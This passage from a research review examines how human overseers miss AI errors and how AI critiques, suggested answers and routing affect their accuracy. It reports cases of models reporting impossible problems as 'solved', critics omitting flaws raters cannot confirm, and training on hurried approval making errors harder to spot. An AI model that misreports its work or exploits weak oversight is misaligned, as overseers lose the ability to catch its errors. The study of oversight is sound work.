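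Accepting nearly everything is sensible when errors do little harm, when someone can easily undo them, or when a later step will catch them. Evans and colleagues make the same point about perception, arguing that a person who thinks they have seen a flying saucer is usually right to doubt it.

A high threshold is dangerous when one error can do thousands of times more harm than a delay, as when an AI system asks for permission to delete a company's records. The formula then gives a low threshold, but people who have approved hundreds of harmless requests may keep the high one they learned from approving them. If overseers' verdicts are used to train the model, overseers with a high threshold would also reward nearly all of its remaining errors. The calculation also depends on *a*, which can change without the overseer noticing.

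### A medical AI that stopped being reliable

*Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions*, a randomised trial published in npj Digital Medicine in November 2026, tested this last problem. Neely (2026) reports in *A human in the loop is not a control* that 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability in steps from 90% to 60%, 50% and finally 0%.

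The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six of them (12.5%) volunteered that the AI had got worse. When asked directly, 37.5% said so.

Anyone who loses a good adviser may do worse, so the fall in accuracy alone does not prove that physicians relied on the AI too much. It is stronger evidence that few of them noticed the change. In the final block, the AI was always wrong, and the researchers also deliberately mismatched the audio and visual cues. Physicians rejected the AI's advice and made the correct diagnosis only somewhat more than half the time.

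The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory, 38% of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. Neely reports that the researchers call their results initial evidence and recommend that organisations monitor the AI systems they use. A hospital that compares thousands of AI diagnoses with later test results could detect a drop in accuracy from 90% to 60% that no single physician would notice.

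### Does using AI agents erode the skill to check them?

In those experiments, people knew how to do the task but failed to use that knowledge. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people may also lose that knowledge over time. The paper is about AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own and ask a user to approve some of them.

One argument about AI agents builds on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less its operator practises and the less prepared they are when it fails. An agent acts faster than its user can read, so the user approves request after request and stops paying attention. The user also gets less practice at the task because the agent does the work. If developers then treat approvals as signs of success in training, the agent learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries,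 which make careful checking even less likely.

Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which people took fluent writing or the presence of citations as signs of accuracy, and in which experienced programmers assumed that code was correct because it passed its tests. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a similar result from a controlled study, in which 36 people supervising a coding agent felt confident while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a fault. This is good evidence that people check agents badly, but it does not show that the same people used to check better.

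The evidence for a lasting loss of skill is weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study that found reduced connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, and they call this initial evidence. But the participants weren't overseeing an AI, and lower connectivity during a task doesn't show that they lost skill. Mitchell and colleagues also rely on programmers' own accounts of boredom and fatigue. The link from approvals to training is still a prediction, which they call a potential feedback loop. However, the RLHF experiment with passages and programs showed that optimising for a hurried overseer's approval can make errors harder to catch.

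A study of doctors in Poland comes closer to measuring skill. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported that after clinics introduced AI for colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in 22.4% of patients, down from 28.4% before. The researchers did not assign clinics at random, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop.

Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns something for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must follow as they happen. This difference may make adaptation harder, but it doesn't show whether adaptation will fail. To find out, researchers would need to measure what share of errors the same overseers catch before and after months of working with agents.

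### Planting errors and moving the threshold

If people miss errors because they expect few, an organisation can plant some. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-rays of real bags. But according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven ways to help people find more of the rare targets, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

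The first experiment in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) had a better result. In it, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 25 of which contained a T. Adding 50 displays with a planted T and immediate feedback helped students find more of the real Ts without noticeably increasing false alarms, whether the added displays were spread out or shown in a burst that also included displays without a T.

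When the planted targets were spread out, they raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. Reaching 25% with a model that is wrong 1% of the time would take 32 planted errors for every 100 real outputs. In later experiments, Becker and colleagues found that the benefit depended on how closely the planted targets resembled the real ones. Planted errors may therefore help overseers catch familiar kinds of mistakes but do little to help them catch new ones. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity compared with having two people screen each image.

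Planted errors are still useful for measurement. An organisation that plants 85 errors can estimate its overseers' detection rate for that kind of error without waiting for 8,500 real outputs. Mitchell and colleagues recommend giving overseers a break or retraining when they miss planted errors, but warn that employers could turn such monitoring into surveillance.

Adding overseers can increase the number of missed errors. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed students' judgements of whether white blood cells were cancerous. When 10% of the cells were cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones, and a majority vote of seven students missed more. Voting amplifies whatever most individuals do, so it helps only when most of them are right.

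In a field experiment on a medical labelling platform, Epping and colleagues had 290 people judge whether cells were cancerous; 20% were. Some people gave a probability instead of a yes or no. Using cells with known answers, the researchers rescaled each person's estimates, averaged them in groups of nine, and rescaled the averages. These groups missed about 9% of cancerous cells, with a false alarm rate of about 3%, while groups giving yes-or-no answers missed 28%. People's estimates contained useful evidence that was too weak to make them say yes.

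The researchers also trained image classifiers on these labels. Those trained on the yes-or-no answers missed 24% of cancerous cells, so most of the human bias passed into the models. Developers who train on ratings could rescale them the same way, but they would need some outputs whose correctness they already know.

Asking people to commit to a judgement before they see the AI's answer is meant to keep the answer from swaying them. Mitchell and colleagues recommend it, but note that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance. It did not improve performance in the heart-sound trial, where physicians who judged first were right 52% of the time in the final block, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. The trial was small, so the technique may not be harmful, but it did not protect physicians against a malfunctioning system.

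Incentives can help people catch rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards improved detection of rare targets, although how often a target appeared mattered more than its reward. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation and false feedback about performance both helped, but an employer could hardly mislead overseers for long without losing their trust. Paying equally for every correct verdict, as Wen and colleagues did on the passages, makes people worse at catching rare errors, and the effect grows as the model becomes more accurate.

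A different approach is to show people fewer outputs. Suppose an automatic filter picks out 1,000 of the 10,000 outputs above, including 80 of the 100 errors. If the overseer's rates stay the same, they catch 56 errors and make 184 needless objections instead of 1,980. The share of objections that are right rises from 3.4% to 23%. But the share of all errors caught falls from 70% to 56%, because 20 errors never reach a person. The gain depends on whether the filter can recognise the outputs most likely to be wrong, and on whether the overseer would have caught the errors it misses.

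## Do AI-written critiques help people find flaws?

Unlike a filter, which only selects the outputs people see, a critic points out what might be wrong with an output. This could help people catch errors they would miss even when reading attentively. But critiques are useful only if they identify real flaws and the overseer can distinguish these from false ones.

### Training a critic on human examples

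In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained a critic by imitation. A model wrote short summaries of some aspect of a text, such as a story's setting. People marked whether each summary had a flaw, described any flaw they found, and judged whether the model's own critiques were valid and helpful. The researchers trained a single model on all of these tasks so that it could, in principle, use whatever it knew when writing a summary to criticise that summary. In one example, a summary placed a story in a medieval kingdom, and the model's critique was that the story was set in a video game.

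The researchers then asked overseers to write down every flaw they could find in a summary, with no time limit. Some worked alone. Others also saw up to eight critiques from the model, ordered by how helpful the model predicted they would be. These overseers could click a button to copy a critique into their own list and then reword it, but they reworded only 15% of the critiques they used.

Overseers with AI help listed about 50% more flaws than those without it, and most of the flaws they listed came straight from the model. They criticised 78% of the model-written summaries and rated these summaries 4.9 out of 7 on average, compared with 54% and 5.6 for overseers without help. Overseers who accepted every suggestion without checking it would have produced similar results, so these figures do not show that the extra flaws were real.

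Saunders and colleagues had people write misleading summaries, each with a hidden flaw that the writer recorded. Other people reviewing the summaries found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with AI-written critiques. The paper's introduction calls this a 50% increase, but these rates, each with a standard error of five points, imply an increase of about two thirds. The critiques helped reviewers find about a quarter of the planted flaws they would otherwise have missed.

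The writers of the misleading summaries also judged the other criticisms, and considered 71% valid when the overseer had help and 73% when the overseer worked alone. With help, the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that the number of invalid ones rose too, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. Every summary in this check had a flaw, so the experiment does not show how often the critic would lead people to reject a sound one.

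### Better critics against harder answers

Saunders and colleagues found that larger models criticised their own answers better, even though those answers were harder to criticise. The researchers tested five models of increasing capability, each criticising its own summaries. People found flaws in more than 85% of the weakest models' summaries but in less than 70% of the best models'.

The more capable models' critiques were helpful more often, even among only the summaries in which a person had already found a flaw. So the improvement did not depend on people overlooking flaws in the better models' summaries.

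The researchers were cautious about extending the trend. Their training data contained more critiques of the larger models' answers, although they thought this mattered little. They had not used reinforcement learning, which might change how much critiques improve relative to answers. Results on artificial tasks, such as finding a wrong digit in a sum, were less consistent. People still found human critiques considerably more helpful than those of the best model.

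### A critic that caught more bugs than reviewers

Two years later, an AI critic outperformed the people it was meant to help, at least on short pieces of code. McAleese and colleagues trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to review code that ChatGPT had written. They first paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a review. To make the bugs harder to find, the contractors were told to check that a critic model missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

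Each contractor then ranked three AI-written critiques and their own description of the bug. Because they knew what was wrong with the code, they knew what to look for in a critique. When they compared critiques of code without a known bug, they often disagreed about which was better. The researchers then trained the critic on these rankings with RLHF.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human reviewers did, though they spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. Contractors who did not know who had written each critique preferred CriticGPT's to the human reviewers' more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on bugs that ChatGPT had produced itself. McAleese and colleagues thought the reviewers did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and less because of gaps in their knowledge, for instance of particular Python libraries,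 or the difficulty of the bugs.

The critic also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more claims a critique made, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. To control this, the researchers generated 28 partial or complete critiques of each piece of code and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + λ × number of passages criticised

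A larger λ favours longer critiques, which catch more real bugs but also contain more invented ones. Changing λ mostly moves the critic's threshold for objecting. Training also improved its sensitivity, since CriticGPT caught more bugs with fewer false claims than a version of ChatGPT trained with similar resources. The researchers did not know which λ would produce the best training data.

Both sets of test code contained known bugs, so the main results don't show how overseers with a critic treat correct code. McAleese and colleagues came closer to testing this in a side experiment. They ran the critic on ChatGPT training examples that one rater had called flawless, and when it reported a problem, they asked contractors to look again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, contractors agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. A second rater who reviewed flawless-rated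 answers without critiques gave a similarly poor rating only 6% of the time.

The critic may have singled out the worst answers, or its critiques may have persuaded contractors to give lower ratings. This comparison can't separate these explanations. About three in four of the critic's warnings did not reveal a serious problem. That might be acceptable in exchange for finding errors that nobody had noticed, but someone has to read all the warnings.

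### What the reviewer still added

McAleese and colleagues also tested reviewers who started from CriticGPT's comments. These reviewers wrote more comprehensive critiques than reviewers working alone. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's own, but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints. Contractors preferred them to unaided reviewers' critiques 60% of the time, no better than the 63% for CriticGPT alone.

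The reviewers often kept the critic's comments unchanged or deleted them, and less often added their own, so they mostly helped by removing false claims. This is useful, but only if they can recognise a false claim, and they are less likely to catch flaws the critic missed.

Both the critic and the reviewers struggled with harder problems. In another experiment, McAleese and colleagues showed contractors two solutions to a programming competition problem, one of which passed all the tests. The contractors had 20 minutes to choose the right one and could not run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques of both solutions did not help significantly. The researchers suspected they had given the critic too little computing power, because they had to generate many solutions to find pairs that were hard to tell apart but used only one critique of each solution.

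*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) shows more directly how a critic changes the way people search. The researchers planted 48 problems in 12 small programs. Each of 29 software developers then reviewed one program from scratch, one starting with a review by ChatGPT, and one starting with a review that listed every planted problem. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic.

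ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted problems on average. Developers who began with one of these reviews found a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. If they had searched as well as they did alone, and their misses were independent of ChatGPT's, they would have found about 71% with its help. The expected gain is smaller if developers and ChatGPT tended to find the same problems. But the developers also looked mainly at the lines ChatGPT had commented on, and found almost none of the planted problems it had missed. One problem ChatGPT missed was a number converter that used base 8 for hexadecimal, which is base 16.

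The developers kept 89% of the issues ChatGPT raised, which made their reviews longer, but the additions were mostly minor. When they started with a complete list of the planted problems, they usually reported all of them. So people could pass on a good critic's findings, and the limit in this experiment was how much the critic found. Neither ChatGPT's review nor the complete list saved time or made the developers more confident.

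People and AI seem to notice different problems, so people would add more if they kept looking for the ones AI overlooks. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) compared human comments on 179 proposed code changes with ChatGPT's reviews of the same changes. ChatGPT raised only 10% of the improvements the human reviewers had suggested. It also raised issues they hadn't, and about 40% of those were meaningful.

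Tufano and colleagues suggest showing reviewers the AI's comments only after they have submitted their own. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned trial that would test this with 50 students reviewing research. After a first review, students will either receive AI feedback or continue alone for the same length of time. The researchers will count the major problems students find, the false ones they raise and the good judgements they abandon. Reviewing first may not be enough, because physicians who judged heart sounds before seeing an AI's answer did no better when the AI failed.

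### Newer critics and the people who use them

The models in these experiments are old, and recent tests with human participants are few and small. The most direct is *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025), by a different group from the one that ran the RLHF experiment. It gave 32 people multiple-choice questions in mathematics and English that were too hard for most of them. They answered without AI help, with two AI answers to compare, or with those two answers and two AI critiques of them. The AI answers and critiques came from one of two sizes of the Qwen2.5 model.

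| Questions and model | Person alone | With two AI answers | With answers and critiques | AI after critiquing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion parameters | 44% | 53% | 56% | 48% |
| Mathematics, 72 billion parameters | 44% | 69% | 70% | 62% |
| English, 7 billion parameters | 34% | 59% | 67% | 62% |
| English, 72 billion parameters | 34% | 67% | 64% | 66% |

In the study by Wen, Lou and colleagues, most of the gain in people's accuracy came from seeing the AI's answers. Adding critiques changed accuracy by about 3, 2, 8 and −3 percentage points, or one to five answers, given what appear to be 64 judgements in each condition. Also showing people critiques of the critiques lowered accuracy in three of the four cases. The researchers consider critiques promising because people who saw them usually did better than the AI that wrote them.

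The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got right or always got wrong. On the remaining questions, two AI answers may well differ, and the difference alerts a person that something is wrong. The experiment does not include cases where a model makes the same mistake every time, which give an overseer no such warning.

Newer models still make false criticisms. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. They judged 92.3% of the top-rated human reviewer's points correct. The share was 6 to 10 percentage points lower for GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro, but the scientists judged the models' correct points more significant. An editor with the expertise to discard the false points could benefit from such a review, but the study did not test whether AI reviews help people judge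 papers better.

A shared critique may also make people's judgements more alike. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people who worked from the same AI critique rated a paper 5, 5, 5 and 6. The conference's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four ratings prove little, but if critiques do have this effect, a vote among overseers who read the same critique will remove fewer mistakes.

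*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tests another aid to checking, a display that lists what a task requires and what an AI agent assumed while doing it. People found errors faster with the display and were more confident, but it had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

### Recognising a flaw and stating it

A critic can help an overseer only with the flaws it describes. To test whether their models detected flaws that their critiques left out, Saunders and colleagues compared two ways of choosing the better of two summaries by the same model. In the first, the model estimated how likely each summary was to contain a flaw, and the researchers chose the one with the lower estimate. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, a person judged whether the critique was valid and how serious the flaw was, and the researchers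 chose the summary with the less serious flaw. If the first method picks better summaries, the model can apparently detect flaws that it can't or doesn't explain.

The first method did better on summaries, by about the same amount at every model size. It also did better on a type of logic puzzle, but critiques did better on addition and reading-comprehension questions. The gap could come from something other than hidden knowledge about flaws. For instance, the model might have recognised a particular writer's style and learned that this writer often made mistakes.

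McAleese and colleagues looked for the gap again in 2024 and found that critic models could catch bugs that a classifier missed. They trained classifiers to tell whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The classifier therefore did not measure everything the models could detect, and the researchers left open whether the gap exists.

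The gap matters more as overseers become less able to find flaws themselves. Let *h* be the share of flaws an overseer would find alone. Of the flaws the overseer misses, suppose the critic recognises a share *r*, states a share *s* of those it recognises, and convinces the overseer of a share *v* of those it states. The detection rate is then

*d* = *h* + (1 − *h*) × *r* × *s* × *v*

With *r* and *v* at 90%, an overseer who finds half of the flaws alone detects about 74% of them if the critic states 60% of the flaws it recognises, and about 90% if it states them all. The corresponding rates for an overseer who can find none alone are 49% and 81%. Leaving recognised flaws unstated lowers detection by 16 points for the first overseer and 32 for the second. If the critic makes people search less, as it seemed to do with the software developers, the share of flaws they find alone (*h*) falls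 even when the work is no harder.

Training can lower *s*. One version of CriticGPT learned to leave out many kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Training on human ratings could similarly teach a critic to leave out flaws that people can't confirm, because raters would have no reason to score those critiques highly. In this way, rewarding a model for convincing people could affect the critic as well as the AI it checks.

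One way to raise *v* is to require evidence that the overseer can check. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) defines a critique as a claim and a "witness", such as a counterexample or a failed test. The critique is valid only if a particular checker with a limited budget can confirm it. A critic may also claim that an answer is too obscure to verify and point to the missing step. An overseer could then reject an answer without knowing whether it is wrong, but would also reject correct answers that are poorly explained.

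Recent reasoning models can sometimes recognise an error without mentioning it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) inserted errors into models' written reasoning and found that the models could still give the right final answer without pointing out the error. The models' internal activity also differed between correct and altered reasoning. But when a model's own reasoning was wrong, it corrected the final answer in at most 1.9% of cases. As with the probe in the RLHF experiment, success with inserted errors did not carry over to the model's own errors.

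Yang and Wang (2026), in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved*, examined the gap in current models. They wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems, each with a solvable version and a version made impossible by changing one fact. In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push it up but not hold it down. The beam's left end should lift by 3.49 mm, but the impossible version includes a measurement showing that it sank by 2.84 mm. Each of 14 models had to end its answer with "solved" or "cannot solve", and the instructions did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

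Three models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, each rejected all 30 impossible problems. Three other recent models, all from Anthropic, failed to reject a combined 12 out of 90. All 12 replies described the flaw, but in 11 of them the model solved a corrected problem and still reported the original as solved. Six of the 11 disclosed the correction in the structured part that a program would read, and five disclosed it only in the text of the answer. An overseer who read only the final status would have missed all 11, while a careful reader could have caught them.

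Solving problems and rejecting impossible ones were partly separate abilities. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 16 of 25 ordinary problems and rejected 28 of 30 impossible ones, while Anthropic's Opus 4.8 solved 19 but rejected only seven. The paired problems also revealed that one open-weight model was objecting without finding a flaw. It rejected ten impossible problems and 14 solvable ones, each time on the grounds that the calculation was too hard to do by hand.

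Part of the gap depended on how the models were asked to answer. Yang and Wang retested four models, replacing the option "cannot solve" with "flawed" and asking them to name and explain the defect. Three models then rejected significantly more impossible problems, but three also solved fewer of the valid ones.

AI raters sorted the replies by whether they mentioned the flaw. This method can't detect when a model recognised a flaw but didn't mention it, because the reply would look the same as if the model had noticed nothing. To find such cases, researchers would have to compare what a model writes with a separate measure of what it knows, and neither the classifiers nor the probes have provided a reliable one so far.

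## Do people still correct the AI when it suggests the answers?

Some AI tools suggest answers instead of critiquing them, and the overseer can accept or replace each suggestion. If people accept good suggestions and replace bad ones, they and the AI together should do better than either alone. Researchers call this complementarity.

In most experiments, people working with an AI have not outperformed the better of the two working alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, people with an AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of person or AI alone by 0.23.

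Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people outperformed the AI, people and AI together beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments they describe, the AI was right 73% of the time on two different tasks. People classifying photographs of birds scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. People looking for fake hotel reviews scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, so they would have done better by accepting all of the AI's answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at deciding when to trust the AI. Showing people the AI's explanations or its confidence made no significant difference.

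### How much people could add

Two equally accurate judges can correct each other only if they get different questions right. Shi and colleagues define the opportunity as the share of questions that people answer correctly and the model gets wrong, and the risk as the share that the model answers correctly and people get wrong. A perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either side has it, would have an accuracy equal to the model's accuracy plus the opportunity. Its accuracy would exceed that of the better side by the smaller of the opportunity and the risk.

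The 3,957 questions came from eight datasets and resembled the work of overseeing AI, such as deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive, whether a household robot should carry out an instruction, or whether a factual claim was true. Raters recruited on Prolific answered them with and without help. Without help, committees of three raters scored 62.5%, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 65.3%. Only the committees were right on 12.7% of questions (the opportunity), and only the AI was right on 15.5% (the risk). Someone who always chose the correct answer when the two disagreed would have scored 78.0%.

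If people's mistakes had been unrelated to Sonnet's, the opportunity to correct Sonnet would have been about 22% of questions (62.5% of the 34.7% that Sonnet got wrong). Even so, people's mistakes overlapped with Sonnet's less than the mistakes of another model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash. People were no more accurate than Gemini on the questions that Shi and colleagues held back for testing, but a perfect chooser between Sonnet and people would have scored 79.1% on them, compared with 74.9% for one choosing between Sonnet and Gemini.

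People's advantage over Sonnet was largest on particular kinds of question. In one group of household tasks, people refused 48 unsafe instructions that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet refused only two that people accepted. Sonnet also called 31 honest reports about insider trading deceptive when people had judged them correctly. People made that mistake on two reports that Sonnet judged correctly, though they also missed four deceptive reports that Sonnet caught.

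### What suggested answers did to those corrections

Shi and colleagues tested two forms of help. In the first, Sonnet offered up to three candidate answers with a short reason for each. To discourage raters from deferring to Sonnet, the researchers put the candidates in random order and hid Sonnet's confidence. In the second, Gemini split the task into smaller questions, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

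When people were given the candidate answers, their overall accuracy barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong, it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. Sonnet got 34.7 of every 100 questions wrong, so people corrected 12.7 of those errors without the candidate answers (34.7 × 36.7%) and 7.1 with them (34.7 × 20.6%). The other entries in the table follow from the accuracies that Shi and colleagues report.

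| Per 100 questions | People without help | People with Sonnet's candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 49.8 | 54.6 |
| Only people right | 12.7 | 7.1 |
| Only Sonnet right | 15.5 | 10.7 |
| Both wrong | 22.0 | 27.6 |

People corrected 5.6 fewer of Sonnet's errors and got 4.8 more answers right where Sonnet was already right. These changes nearly cancelled out in their overall accuracy, but someone who always chose the better of the person's answer and Sonnet's would now score only 72.4%. With Gemini's smaller questions, people also corrected fewer of Gemini's own errors, although their overall accuracy rose slightly.

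In one case, a trading agent bought shares after repeated insider tips and then told its manager about the tips, so the answer key classed its report as not deceptive. All three raters who worked without help agreed with the key, with confidence of 50% to 75%. Sonnet suggested the right answer, but it also suggested the wrong one, on the grounds that the agent was trying to obscure why it had traded. All three raters who saw these suggestions deferred to the wrong one and chose "deceptive", though with confidence of only 25% to 50%.

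More generally, when Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong and another was right, raters rarely picked the right one. Among responses that picked a listed candidate, only 11% picked the right one in the deception dataset, and 16% did in a dataset about which of two replies a user preferred. Raters did not know which candidate was Sonnet's favourite, so the reasons it gave may have persuaded them.

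Splitting up the task did not keep people independent either, because Gemini usually answered most of the parts. On questions about cultural knowledge, it answered 96% of the parts. In another case, raters had to choose between two replies to a writer worried about streaming audiences. Gemini split this choice into smaller questions, including which reply was more empathetic and which was better overall, and answered both in favour of the wrong reply. All three raters with this help chose that reply, while all three without help chose the other.

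Shi and colleagues call these comparisons observational. They ran the conditions in separate studies during July and August 2026, and their records do not show that they assigned people to conditions at random. They also sorted the questions by whether the model was right when it answered alone, but its advice to raters sometimes gave a different answer. On two datasets the model could search the web when answering alone but not when advising, so some of the harm on factual questions probably came from worse advice.

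The researchers also found and corrected two mistakes in their comparison before reporting the results. They had mixed in older data, so some unassisted committees had more than seven votes while assisted ones had about three, and the extra votes made the unassisted committees look better. On one dataset, their software discarded a quarter of the unassisted answers because of how people had typed them, which made one form of help look better. The fall of about 15 points on cases where the model was wrong appeared with both models and both forms of help, so it is hard to explain as an accident of one condition, though only a randomised trial could measure the effect properly.

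### Evidence without a verdict

If seeing the suggested answer leads people to accept the AI's mistakes, a tool could show them the evidence the AI found but withhold its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Raters judged whether single sentences from Gemini's answers to users were accurate. An AI fact-checker searched the web, picked out quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict with a confidence level. The researchers split the raters into ten groups of about 72 people and showed each group a different part of this output or none of it.

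They looked most closely at the 280 sentences where the fact-checker's confidence was lowest. It was right on 60.5% of them. The table compares three of the groups on those sentences.

| What raters saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
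| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

The 45% is calculated from the other figures in that row and does not appear in the paper. People who saw the verdict and reasoning did best where the fact-checker was right, but much worse than unaided people where it was wrong. Showing its confidence, warning that the information could be misleading, and offering a bonus of an hour's pay for at least 80% accuracy did not prevent this over-reliance. Only the group that saw search results and quotations did significantly better overall than the group without help.

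There are only two possible verdicts, so anyone who is right when the AI is wrong has disagreed with it. The third column is therefore the detection rate, and 100% minus the second column is the false alarm rate. By the sensitivity formula given earlier, raters scored about 0.85 without help, 1.18 with the quoted evidence, and 0.95 with the reasoning and verdicts. Showing the verdict mostly made people less willing to disagree with the AI. The quotations made them better at telling when it was wrong, probably because a quotation can be sound even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from it.

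The benefit faded in a third round, when Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more practice at checking facts. Their accuracy without help on the full set of 1,918 sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. On the uncertain sentences, the quotations no longer improved accuracy, and showing raters everything, including the AI's confidence, lowered it from 74.1% to 70.0%. A tool that helps new raters can therefore make experienced ones less accurate, so an organisation would have to keep testing it as its raters improve.

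People may also need to learn when to trust an AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis and found that only ten had conditions in which participants learned whether their answers were right. When people saw the AI's explanations and got this feedback, they and the AI together tended to outperform the better of the two alone by 0.3 standard deviations, but with explanations and no feedback they fell short of it by 0.31.

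This is a reason to think that the meta-analysis understates what people and AI can do together, but the evidence is weak. The positive estimate rests on 24 results, and its range of uncertainty includes zero. No study had varied feedback while holding everything else constant, and the researchers call for experiments that do. In the first sandwiching experiment, participants seem to have learned little from such feedback. Feedback is hardest to provide where oversight matters most, because someone must already know the right answer.

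### Sending only some questions to people

Another way to keep people's judgement independent is to collect their answers and the AI's separately and then choose between them. In the simplest version, called routing, a system uses the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's answer otherwise.

Jain and colleagues improved accuracy by giving people only the sentences the fact-checker was uncertain about. They ran the fact-checker 50 times on each sentence, dropped badly formatted outputs and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining outputs that agreed with the majority. They counted the 280 sentences where that share was 62% or less as uncertain. In the first round, a majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of these sentences, 10.8 points better than the fact-checker. They made up 14.6% of the set, so handing them to people raised overall accuracy by 1.6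 points (14.6% × 10.8), from 87.7% to 89.3%. People voting on every sentence scored only 80.6%.

When people also saw the quotations, routing reached 91.3%. Some of the extra gain may come from practice, because that round was open to people who had taken part before. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the gain. This probably inflates the result a little, although a range of other thresholds also beat the AI alone.

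*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested routing on a wider range of work: exam questions for experts, long stories, factual questions, puzzles and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini scored 68.9%, and the majority vote of people scored 49.9%. The best routing rule scored 69.3%, which is about four more correct answers out of 952 than the model alone. The researchers estimated that the study had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

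Xu and colleagues also gave people GPT-5-mini's two likeliest answers on the questions where it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, about the same as the model's 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points on questions the model got right. On questions it got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance. This is weaker evidence of over-reliance than Shi and colleagues' result, because people did not get worse on the questions the model got wrong. However, few people could answer these questions unaided, so they had fewer right answers to give up.

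Splitting these questions into parts raised accuracy on the stories by 25 points but did not help detect deception. The model divided a conversation by its subject, such as gardening advice, and none of the parts covered whether the AI giving the advice was behaving suspiciously.

Shi and colleagues gained almost nothing from routing, even though the people in their study were nearly as accurate as the model and had more to contribute. They tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination in hindsight, accuracy averaged 0.3 points below that of the better side alone. With Sonnet and unaided people, the best rule scored 68.0% on the test questions. Sonnet alone scored 67.0%, and a perfect chooser would have scored 79.1%.

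To see why the results differ, consider only the questions that a rule sends to people. Let *w* be the share of these that the model gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that people correct, and *e* the share of the model's right answers that people get wrong. Routing helps only if

*w* × *c* > (1 − *w*) × *e*

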